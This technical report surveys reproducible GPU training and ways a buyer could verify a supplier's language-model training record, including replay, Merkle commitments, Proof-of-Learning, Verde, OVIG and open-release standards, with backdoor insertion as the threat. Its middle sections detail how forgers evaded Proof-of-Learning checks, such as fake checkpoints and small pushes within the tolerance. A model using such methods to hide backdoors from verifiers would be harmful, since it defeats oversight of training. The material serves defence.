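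Changing the number of GPUs changes the calculation. If a supplier trained on 1,024 GPUs and a hospital has 64, each of the hospital's GPUs must handle 16 times as much of every batch. The hospital could in principle split each batch into the same 1,024 shares and add the results in the supplier's order, but it would need to know exactly how the supplier divided the work, and the run would take far longer.

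Ordinary processors have similar limits. Yang and colleagues report that Intel's oneMKL mathematics library gives identical results only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. Intel warns that keeping the instruction type the same can cut speed by more than half.

### Deterministic training on one type of GPU

The simplest remedy is to make processors add their contributions in a set order. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, has a mode that does this, but processors spend time waiting for their turn. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode reduced the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Achanta found that the backward pass took 24% longer in this mode on average, and 19% longer in the equivalent mode of FlashAttention-4. The 37.9% figure is a worst case, which explains much of the difference.

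Qiang and colleagues showed that much of the waiting is avoidable. Suppose four processors must each contribute to four gradients. If they all start with gradient 0, they finish at about the same time and have to queue to add their results. In the researchers' method, processor 0 works through gradients 0, 1, 2, 3, processor 1 through 1, 2, 3, 0, and so on. At any moment each processor is adding to a different gradient, and every gradient still receives its contributions in a fixed order. Causal attention needs a more complicated schedule because some processors have more work than others. In a simplified model, the best schedule takes about half as long as the standard one. The gain was smaller on real GPUs, which also spend time on communication and have limited fast memory. The backward pass ran up to 1.28 times as fast as in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode, and a whole layer ran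 about 5% faster on average. The researchers, some of whom work at ByteDance, say this fits the company's experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

Processors can also do many additions at once while keeping a fixed order. If they always combine the same pairs, then pairs of pairs, they can add 1,024 numbers in 10 rounds instead of 1,023 consecutive steps. Yang and colleagues changed the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, so that it enforces this kind of order. Of the 27 kernels they tested on two types of GPU, 19 ran within 10% of their speed without a fixed order. They also built a checker that runs before an autotuner times different versions of a kernel. The checker works out which versions will give identical bits, so the autotuner can look for the fastest version within one such group.

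Achanta avoids the problem by adding whole numbers, whose sum does not depend on order. Suppose three processors have contributions of 0.3004, −0.1002 and 0.0007, and all count in thousandths. They round these to 300, −100 and 1, which add up to 201 in any order. The result is 0.201, while the exact sum is 0.2009. The real kernel uses much finer units. Before the addition starts, it calculates an upper limit on the total from the largest values in the inputs, then chooses a unit small enough to be accurate but large enough that the total fits in a 32-bit integer.

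On eight typical model configurations, this backward pass was about 5% faster than the fastest nondeterministic kernel, and its gradients were as accurate as FlashAttention-3's. A complete training step for the one-billion-parameter model took within 0.5% of the usual time. Three runs of 2,000 steps ended with bit-for-bit identical weights. This is strong evidence that determinism need not slow training much, but the test used a single H100 GPU and about 33 million tokens, whereas large models train on trillions of tokens and thousands of GPUs.

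A long run also has to be able to resume after an interruption. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023), a training framework from Stanford University, gives the same result from the same code, data and configuration, even if the run stops and resumes from a checkpoint. It uses Google's numerical library JAX, which generates random numbers deterministically and lets the programmer control the generator's state, so a resumed run can continue the original sequence. Levanter can run on GPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, but identical results depend on using the same configuration.

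### Training across different types of GPU

A buyer who cannot obtain the supplier's type of GPU needs operations that give the same bits on both types. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of such operations, called RepOps, as part of a protocol for settling disputes about who ran a computation correctly. When multiplying matrices, RepOps computes different output numbers in parallel, but adds the products for each output number one by one, in the same order on every GPU. It also replaces functions such as exponentials and sines, which different chips may compute differently.

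The paper puts the overhead on large matrix multiplications at under 30%, but its more detailed results are less favourable. They show overheads of 30% to 60% in general, about 35% on one older GPU, the T4, and 60% to 70% on another, the RTX 3090. Training a complete model costs more:

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
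| Llama, 1 billion parameters, training | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, training | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, training | T4 (16 GB) | 258% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

RepOps slows smaller models more because it leaves more of the GPU idle, and DistilBERT also uses several operations that the researchers had not optimised. These figures compare RepOps with PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic. Most large runs use smaller formats, for which GPUs are much faster, so switching to RepOps would slow them by more than the table shows. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic because GPUs follow the common standard for it more consistently than the standards for smaller formats. It also works on only one GPU at a time. Arun and colleagues expect the same principle to work on several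 GPUs if the runs also fix how they divide the work and combine the results, but they leave this to future work.

### What the results on inference add

Inference means running a finished model. It is easier to make repeatable than training because it has no backward pass and does not update the weights. Repeatable inference therefore does not show that two training runs would match.

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. The number of requests affects which kernel the server uses and how it divides the sums, so the same prompt can get different answers in batches of different sizes. In September 2025, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which process each request the same way regardless of the others. According to Cooper and colleagues, these kernels made matrix multiplication about 20% slower and still gave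 different results on different types of GPU.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how batching affected four models' probabilities for possible next tokens on three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The pattern was similar for every model and GPU. Batching is therefore most likely to change a model's answer when no token has a probability close to 1.

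Cooper and colleagues went further with ReproFuse, a set of kernels for a model's linear layers, which do most of the multiplication. ReproFuse avoids tensor cores, never autotunes, and uses only the matrices' dimensions to set the order of additions in every sum. It gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, the A100, L40S and H100, in all seven test multiplications. An earlier method, LayerCast, uses 32-bit arithmetic as ReproFuse does, but relies on NVIDIA's own library. It did not give identical bits on all three GPUs in any of the tests.

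They then gave three language models four sets of problems. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the output differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the set. With ReproFuse, the outputs were identical in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and set. In the twelfth, the output for one problem differed by a token, but the final answer was the same. The researchers traced this to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not control. A difference of about 0.00000006 in the first layer grew until it changed the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores. They also found that using ten times more precision makes such changes about ten times rarer, but no precision short of exactness eliminates them.

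ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is slower than ordinary inference, so ReproFuse may still be slower than ordinary inference.

Some differences came from the date in the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Llama's standard template inserts the current date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts on different GPUs. This changed the output on up to 37.6% of problems until the researchers used one fixed date in every prompt. Debian's volunteers had found the same kind of fault in software that records its build date.

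### DeepSeek-V4

The largest documented case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The engineers wanted training to be reproducible, and pretraining, later training and inference to agree bit for bit. Agreement between training and inference matters in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another calculates how likely the model was to give them. If the two programs round differently, the model learns from slightly wrong probabilities.

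The engineers changed three parts of the backward pass:

- In attention, each processor on a GPU now adds its gradients to a separate buffer, and the GPU then combines the buffers in a fixed order.
- The models are mixtures of experts, which means that they send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, often on other GPUs. Data from several GPUs used to compete for places in the same buffer. Each GPU now puts its tokens in order before sending them, and the receiving GPU keeps the data from different senders apart.
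- One matrix multiplication has an output only 24 numbers wide, so it still needs split-K for small batches. The kernel now saves the partial sums separately, and another kernel adds them in a fixed order.

DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most other places. For inference, it wrote two attention kernels that divide the work differently but add in the same order, so a request gets the same bits from either one.

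*DeepSeek-V4* describes the total overhead as "minimal" and the overhead of batch-invariant inference as negligible, but gives no percentage for the total. It says the new matrix multiplication is at least as fast as standard split-K in most major cases. This makes it credible that determinism is practical for a leading developer, but outsiders cannot tell whether the overhead was 1% or 10%. DeepSeek could also design the model, kernels and training system together, which few organisations can do.

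DeepSeek's engineers can use determinism to investigate faults. If the loss suddenly jumps, they can rerun that part of training and see the same jump. Someone who has only downloaded the weights cannot do this, because a matching rerun requires DeepSeek's data, code and settings, suitable hardware, and the random numbers that the training system uses to round some gradients before GPUs exchange them. Determinism makes an exact check possible, but a buyer can carry one out only if DeepSeek shares all these things.

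### The price, and what remains undemonstrated

Developers can choose to make training bitwise reproducible, but this slows it down. On one type of GPU the slowdown can be very small, such as Achanta's 0.5%, although a developer using standard tools may lose a fifth or more of the speed of attention's backward pass. Matching results across GPU types slows training much more. RepOps adds at least 67% to the training time of even a small language model.

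No published demonstration yet shows two large training runs reaching identical weights on different GPU types, different numbers of GPUs, or chips from different manufacturers. RepOps works on one GPU and in 32-bit arithmetic, while ReproFuse covers only inference and leaves out attention. Training in 16-bit formats on tensor cores is harder to match across GPU types because the circuits differ. Batch-invariant kernels would only partly solve the problem of changing the number of GPUs. They can keep the calculation for each training example the same, but the run must still add the gradients from all the examples, and the order of that sum depends on how the run divides the batch.

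These differences don't matter to a buyer who only wants to replace the supplied model. A buyer who wants to check the supplier's weights should ask which GPUs the supplier used, how many, how it divided the work and which software versions it ran, and rent the same equipment if possible. Alternatively, the supplier can log some of its rounding decisions during training so that a different type of GPU can round the same way.

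## Checking a supplier's training record by rerunning parts of it

Rerunning a supplier's whole training run takes about as much computation as the original run. Rerunning a few parts takes much less, provided the supplier kept a training transcript, a record of the run that includes its data, code, settings and checkpoints. Replay means rerunning all or part of such a transcript to see whether it produces the recorded weights.

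Each checkpoint ends one segment of training and starts the next, so a checker can test any segment on its own. To test the segment after checkpoint 412, the checker loads that checkpoint, trains on the data the supplier declared for the segment, and compares the result with checkpoint 413. The optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, usually keeps running averages of past gradients, so a checkpoint must include the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The declared inputs lead to the delivered model if every segment passes, the first checkpoint holds the declared starting weights, and the last checkpoint is the delivered model.

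### Fixing the record before the check

The supplier must not be able to rewrite the transcript after learning which segments the checker has picked. Hash functions prevent this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the supplier to that file. The supplier can keep the contents private for now but cannot later hand over a different file that matches the hash.

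A Merkle tree commits the supplier to many files with a single hash. With 1,024 checkpoints, the supplier hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get 512 new hashes, then 256, and so on until one is left, called the root. To show later that checkpoint 413 was in the tree, the supplier hands over the checkpoint and ten hashes, one from each level below the root, and the checker uses them to recompute the root.

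A typical check has four steps:

1. The supplier trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and publishes hashes that commit it to the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
2. The checker picks segments using random numbers that the supplier could not have predicted.
3. The supplier hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the checker confirms that they match the published hashes.
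4. The checker replays the segments and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

### The chance of catching an altered segment

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, the supplier altered one of them, and the checker replays 13 at random. The chance of catching the alteration is 13/1,000, or 1.3%. In general, if the supplier altered a of N segments and the checker replays q, the chance that at least one altered segment is among them is

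1 − C(N − a, q) / C(N, q)

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. The table gives the results for 1,000 segments.

| Segments altered | 13 replayed | 100 replayed | 500 replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 75% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Replaying random segments of a training run is good at catching a supplier that cheats throughout, for instance by skipping a tenth of the work, but poor at catching a single alteration. Cutting the run into shorter segments doesn't help if the checker replays the same share of the run. The checker can improve the odds by replaying more, or by running a quick test on every segment and replaying the suspicious ones. It should always replay the last segment, since a supplier that tampers with a finished model needs to falsify only that one.

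These figures assume that the checker recognises an altered segment on replaying it, which has turned out to be difficult.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed replay mainly as a way to settle who owns a model. The real owner can produce a transcript, and they argued that a thief with only the final weights could not forge one using less computation than training took.

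In their scheme, the checker first runs a statistical test of whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. It then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and replays the largest moves in each pass through the data. Honest training tends to move in small steps, whereas a forger who joins two unrelated runs leaves a large jump. Because of GPU nondeterminism, even an honest replay rarely gives exactly the recorded weights, so the checker accepts a segment if

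distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the replayed one, and δ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that rounding causes, but much smaller than the distance between two independent runs.

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) forged transcripts with much less work than training takes, as they describe in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Their main attack starts from the stolen weights. The forger invents starting weights and places false checkpoints along a straight line from them to the stolen weights, so close together that each step is much shorter than δ. The forger then adjusts the training examples until they produce almost no gradient. When the checker replays a segment, the weights barely move, so they end up within δ of the next false checkpoint.

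Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on lax settings. In one experiment, it worked when the checkpoints were 100 steps apart and the tolerance allowed the weights to differ by 10%, but failed when they cut both numbers by a factor of ten. They also devised attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. One exploits the rule of replaying the largest moves. The forger makes those moves genuine, so the checker never replays the false ones. Selecting moves at random would remove this weakness, but the odds in the table would then apply.

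The tolerance is harder to set. Suppose replaying an honest supplier's segment gives weights up to 0.01 away from the recorded ones, and the checker allows 0.02 to avoid rejecting honest suppliers. A dishonest supplier can then push the weights by 0.01 in the same direction in every segment. Each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, which already includes the earlier pushes, so the checker sees only one push at a time. Over 1,000 segments, the pushes could total 10, unless ordinary training undoes some of them.

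Fang and colleagues suggested making the tolerance proportional to the size of each update. This stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove it would stop future attacks, because nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, still listed a robust version of Proof-of-Learning as an unsolved problem.

### A supplier willing to pay for a forgery

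A model thief wants to save computation, but a supplier hiding a backdoor might use more computation to forge a transcript than it used for training. Shavit (2023) described this harder version of the problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a system for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. AI chips would save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer would later have to produce a transcript that accounts for those weights. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips to read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

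The sampling arithmetic applies to chips too. Shavit considers a developer with 1,000 H100 GPUs that each save a hash every ten days on average. Inspectors would need to examine 243 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run the size of GPT-3 within 30 days of its end. With 100,000 chips, the number rises to about 24,300. Larger runs occupy more chips, so catching them takes fewer inspections. The system would also need a register of who owns every chip. Shavit leaves open how to make a transcript that nobody can forge.

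### Proof-of-Training-Data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that question by combining replay with tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment.

The first step limits the supplier's choice of random numbers. The supplier must hash the whole dataset together with a 32-bit number it chooses and use the result as the seed. Changing one bit of the data then changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the examples, so a forger cannot tailor examples to the weights the model will have when it trains on them. The supplier can still choose from about four billion seeds by varying the 32-bit number.

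The next test relies on memorisation. Language models predict text they have just trained on slightly better than similar text they have never seen. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, the researchers measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

M should jump at the checkpoint after the segment containing d. There is no such jump if a forger made the checkpoint by averaging two others. The same measurement can reveal that a supplier skipped as little as 5% of the data declared for a segment. The checker also looks for unusually large weight changes between checkpoints, then reruns the suspicious segments and a few random ones.

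The researchers tested the protocol on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and confirmed the memorisation effect in models of up to one billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. In one test, the supplier secretly added code from GitHub equal to 5% of one segment's data. The memorisation test did not detect this because the checker had no copy of the added code to test. But the weights had changed by a visibly excessive amount, and replaying the segment confirmed the deception.

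The paper reports that checking can take as little as 1.3% of the original training computation, a figure unrelated to the 1.3% chance of detection above. The checker computes losses on four samples, each equal to 1% of the training data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same example, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. This excludes replay. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so replaying one would add another 5.6% of the original computation.

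The main weakness for a buyer worried about backdoors is that a supplier can still add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being noticed. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted through a little extra data or small direct changes to the weights. The seed rule also requires the supplier to have all the data before training starts, which excludes reinforcement learning because the model generates much of its data during training.

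### Logging the rounding decisions

If the checker could reproduce the supplier's weights exactly, the checker would not have to accept small differences that a supplier could use to hide tampering. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact reproduction across different types of GPU by recording how the supplier's machine rounded its results.

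The supplier and the checker both calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the last few digits, which the rounding removes. Occasionally, though, two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 2 and 3. The supplier therefore records whether it rounded up or down whenever a result is close to a boundary, and the checker rounds the same way.

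With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and for a 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The checker had to correct its rounding only 20 to 25 times per training step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the supplier and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the checker.

The size of the log is the main obstacle to using the method on large models. For GPT-2, the log took up 18 to 22 megabytes per step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for the 8.8 billion tokens in Choi and colleagues' experiment would take up more than 300 terabytes, for a model that is tiny by current standards. The checker would need almost none of it, but the supplier has to record it all because it can't tell in advance which decisions the checker will need.

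A dishonest supplier could also log false rounding decisions. If n values could round either way, the supplier could pick the model it liked best from up to 2ⁿ possibilities. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let the supplier plant a chosen backdoor, because every candidate comes from the agreed data and settings and differs only in a few tiny roundings. That seems plausible, but they have not proved it and leave a full analysis to future work.

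### Finding the first disagreement

Exact matching also lets the checker replace random sampling with a complete rerun. This takes at least as much computation as training, but it catches any alteration that changes the weights. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an independent auditor reruns the training and compares its Merkle root with the supplier's. If the roots differ, the two parties search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree, halving the range each time. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning one short segment, so neither party has to trust the other.

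Verde, the protocol from 2025 for which Arun and colleagues built their RepOps library, makes the judge's job much smaller. The client gives the same job to at least two suppliers. If their final hashes differ, a referee settles the dispute in two stages:

1. The suppliers compare the hashes of their checkpoints, rerun the first segment on which they disagree with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until they have found a single training step.
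2. They compare hashes for every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication, until they find the first one that received the same inputs but gave different outputs.

The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A hospital could do this on modest equipment.

The suppliers' extra work depends on how many checkpoints they keep. With 20 at each stage, they rerun 1/20 of the training, then 1/20 of that, and so on, for a total of under 6%. For a model with eight billion parameters, this requires a few hundred gigabytes of storage. With 100 checkpoints, rerunning falls to about 1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. Arun and colleagues estimated these figures for the protocol, and they have demonstrated the exact arithmetic it relies on only for single GPUs.

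Verde guarantees the right result if at least one supplier is honest. If all of them return the same false result, the client accepts it because there is no dispute. The client also pays for the whole job at least twice, which may be reasonable for fine-tuning but is much harder to justify for pretraining a large model.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a buyer who pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model. The method allows for slight differences in results between different GPUs, but is meant to keep the tolerance too tight to be useful to an attacker.

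After replaying a segment, the checker has two sets of weights, the replayed and the recorded. It computes the gradient for each on the same batch of data and compares the two gradients number by number. Before the job starts, somebody has to run the same training honestly on several types of GPU to measure the median, 90th percentile and other percentiles of the differences that normally occur. A segment passes if every percentile is within three times its normal value. The higher percentiles would reveal a large change to a few weights, which a single overall distance could hide.

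The researchers tested this against an attacker who knows the rule and alters the model as much as possible without failing the check. The attacker tried to change 100 predictions on which the model was nearly undecided. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, the attack changed 86% of them when there was no check. With a check based on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, it changed none when the checker replayed one step at a time, 31% with segments of 400 steps, and all of them with segments of 2,000. With OVIG it changed none at any segment length. A memorisation test modelled on Proof-of-Training-Data made no difference to the attack, but the researchers did not test that whole protocol, which also includes replay.

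The overhead estimate covers a million steps of fine-tuning 24.9 million of the model's weights. With five checkers and 5% of the segments replayed, OVIG added 14.3% to the computation. Keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

These results apply only to segments that the checkers replay. If they replay 5% of the segments and the supplier tampers with one, they will miss it 19 times out of 20. OVIG therefore requires a deposit from the supplier, which it loses if any segment fails. In the researchers' example, the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable is about $490 when checkers replay 5% of the segments and about $2,440 when they replay 1%. This should deter a supplier that wants to save on computing, but it may not deter one that expects to gain far more from a working backdoor, and the hospital would still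 have the backdoored model. The scheme also assumes that most of the checkers are honest.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove, without revealing its private data, that it carried out a computation correctly. This is one form of the verified delegation that Goldwasser and colleagues discussed.

On published figures, cryptographic proofs of training require too much computation to be feasible for large language models. In the comparisons by Srivastava and colleagues, the largest network with such a proof is a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11 with ten million parameters, reported by Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024. The proof was only 1.36 megabytes, but generating it took 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images. At that speed, a single pass through a standard set of 50,000 images would take about 48 days. Training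 and auditing with a rounding log took six seconds per step. Arun and colleagues put the zero-knowledge proof at about 15 minutes per step, and estimate that cryptographic proofs in general require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they verify.

### Clean inputs and disclosure

Like an exact rerun, even a perfect check shows only that the delivered weights came from the declared inputs, so a model trained on poisoned data passes. Choi and colleagues list backdoor detection among the uses of a verified transcript, but this also requires someone to audit the code and data.

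That audit requires much more disclosure than replay does. A checker who replays 13 of 1,000 segments needs to see only about 1.3% of a corpus that the model goes through once, and Jia and colleagues' scheme lets the supplier withhold the rest. Checking whether the corpus is clean requires access to all of it. A zero-knowledge proof makes vetting the data even harder, because it can confirm which data the supplier used while keeping that data hidden.

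Shavit proposes a compromise for suppliers that want to protect trade secrets. The supplier first hands over only hashes. It later loads the actual data and checkpoints onto a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The checker's programs run there and report only the results. The programs could also search the data for forbidden material, though the buyer would have to know what to search for.

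All these arrangements need the supplier's cooperation. Besides training their own models, Choi and colleagues tested their methods on Pythia, a family of language models whose developer, EleutherAI, had already published the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data.

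## What fully open language models release

Choi and colleagues could test their methods on Pythia because EleutherAI had already published the necessary files. Most developers publish far less. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and often the developer releases nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Fully open releases are the best evidence on whether outsiders have the materials they need to rebuild a real language model. Only an actual rebuild can show whether the result matches the original, and one group tried this in 2026 with a model from the open DataDecide suite.

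### What a rebuild needs

To repeat a run exactly, an outsider needs:

- the processed data that went into the model, and preferably the raw data too, so that an auditor can see what the developer's filters removed
- the exact order of the data, because each training step depends on the examples in its batch
- the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens
- the training code, at the version the developer ran
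- the settings, including the seed and the way the run divided its work among GPUs
- a software image, which is a frozen copy of the libraries and tools that the code used
- checkpoints that include the optimiser's state, for replaying part of the run
- logs, which show where the run stopped, restarted or changed course
- the data for post-training, the later stage that turns a base model, which merely continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions

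A hospital that only wants a replacement model can do without most of this, but it would still care about post-training because it would deploy the assistant, not the base model. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks the openness of AI models, lists base model data and finished model data as separate criteria.

### Six releases compared

The table compares six releases with this list. The entries for Olmo 3 and Prelude 9B are based on their developers' announcements. Ai2's *Olmo 3* lists Stanford's Marin and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus as models whose weights, data and code are all public. Amber, from the LLM360 project, passed a trial review by volunteers for the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Every release has to include the tokenizer because the model can't run without it.

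| Model | Public | Missing or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | Weights, data and its exact order, code, checkpoints | Software image, logs |
| Amber (LLM360) | Weights, code, settings, a detailed account of the data | Data order, software image, checkpoints, logs, post-training data |
| Marin (Stanford) | Weights, data, code | Data order, software image, checkpoints, logs, post-training data |
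| Apertus (Swiss AI) | Weights, data, code | Data order, software image, checkpoints, logs, post-training data |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | Weights, data for pretraining and post-training, code, checkpoints | Data order, software image, logs |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM, 2026) | Weights, data for the first 80% of pretraining, code, settings, checkpoints, logs | Data for the last 20%, post-training data, data order, software image, optimiser state |

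Of the items in the right-hand column, only the two kinds of data listed for Prelude are known to be missing. The developers may well have published the others, but this is unconfirmed, so a buyer should ask.

Pythia now matters mainly as a precedent. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, wrote in November 2026 that language models had changed substantially since Pythia's release, and offered five small models called Olmicro to fill the gap. Olmo 3 is much larger, with up to 32 billion parameters, and comes with the broadest promise of the six. Ai2 says it has released the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency.

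Even a full release does not fully determine the later stages of training. In December 2025, Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 21 days on 224 GPUs, using a public dataset. To repeat that run exactly, someone would have to regenerate the same answers the model learned from, so both inference and training would have to match bit for bit.

Swiss AI's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a summary of training content that follows a European Union template, describes the model's training data as "fully transparent and reproducible". If this means that others can assemble the dataset again from its sources, a rebuild depends on those sources staying the same. The summary would not help much with a rebuild, since it gives the number of training images only as between one million and one billion.

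### Prelude 9B and its missing final phase

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, released Prelude 9B in early December 2026. The consortium trained this nine-billion-parameter base model on about ten trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy.

Accounts of the release differ on whether all the training data is public. The consortium's project page describes the data as public and mentions no exception. The announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, also lists the training data among the files released, but a footnote states that the data for the main phase is available while the data for the final phase is "still being packed". Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, reported the same exception, as did GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026), which concluded that researchers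 could not yet reconstruct the whole run.

In the final phase, which the consortium calls annealing, the training program gradually lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. According to OpenEuroLLM, this phase takes up 238,476 of the 1,192,093 steps, or about two trillion tokens. An outsider could try to rebuild the checkpoint from just before annealing, but not the finished base model. This gap matters to a buyer worried about tampering, because the end of a run is the part most worth replaying.

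The release is otherwise unusually helpful, because the consortium states how it divided the work among GPUs, which anyone repeating the training exactly must know. Each batch had 2,048 sequences of text, and each copy of the model occupied four GPUs. The 1,024 GPUs therefore held 256 copies, and each copy processed eight sequences per step in two groups of four.

The run saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens. These checkpoints divide the run into roughly 500 segments, so replaying one would take about 0.2% of the original computation. However, the consortium's mid-2026 description of the published checkpoints listed the weights, the tokenizer and some sample outputs, but no optimiser state. Without that state, a replay that starts in the middle of the run cannot match exactly, though it might come close. With Prelude's settings, a gradient's influence on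 the slower of the optimiser's two running averages falls below 1% of its starting value within about 90 steps, so most of a 2,400-step segment would run with nearly correct averages. The checker would still have to choose a tolerance, with the same problems this caused for Proof-of-Learning.

The consortium's links to its data listing lead to the current version of the files, which can change, so anyone planning a rebuild should record the exact version now.

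### What the two openness standards require

The best-known standards for open AI disagree about training data. The Open Source Initiative adopted *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a pass/fail standard, in October 2024. For a system to pass, its developer must release the weights, the complete code for processing data and training, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", but not always the data itself. The definition sorts data into four classes, and the last column of the table below shows what each class means for a rebuild.

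| Class of data | What the developer must provide | What an outsider can rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | The data | The same dataset |
| Public: anyone may inspect it where it is | Full details of where to find it | The same dataset, while the sources last |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it | The same dataset, if the third party still supplies that version |
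| Unshareable: for example, patient records | A detailed description | A similar dataset |

The OSI gives the example of a hospital that uses such a description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. This would help a hospital replace a model, because its own records would not contain any poisoned examples that an attacker had planted in the original ones. But a "substantially equivalent" model can't be used to check the supplier's weights, because it would differ from them whether or not they had been tampered with. An early draft of the definition stated the aim more plainly. As the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* put it, a skilled person should be able to recreate the system with "the same or similar data".

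*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) introduced a system that grades releases instead of passing or failing them. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025) sets out its three classes, each of which includes everything in the one below. Class III, "Open Model", covers the weights and documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the training code. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints. A well-documented open-weight model can therefore reach Class III but fail the OSI's definition, and a model trained on private medical records can meet that definition without reaching Class I. Class I is more useful than the OSI's definition to someone planning a rebuild, but it does not guarantee that the release includes the exact order of the data or a software image.

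Critics of the OSI's definition think it lets developers withhold too much. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say*, one expert, Zaitsev, objects to the "obtainable" and "unshareable" classes and argues that a system is open source only if its training data is freely available to everyone. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the OSI's forum, suggests requiring, as a compromise, that the data be public even if its licence is not open. It answers the complaint that datasets are too big to share by pointing out that Amazon's cloud division already hosts Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, for free.

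The framework has also been criticised for the opposite reason, that its top grade is too lenient about licences. Another forum post, in the thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, notes that Class I accepts datasets under any licence or none. This matters less to someone who only wants to download the data today, but if nobody has permission to republish a dataset, it may disappear when its first host takes it down.

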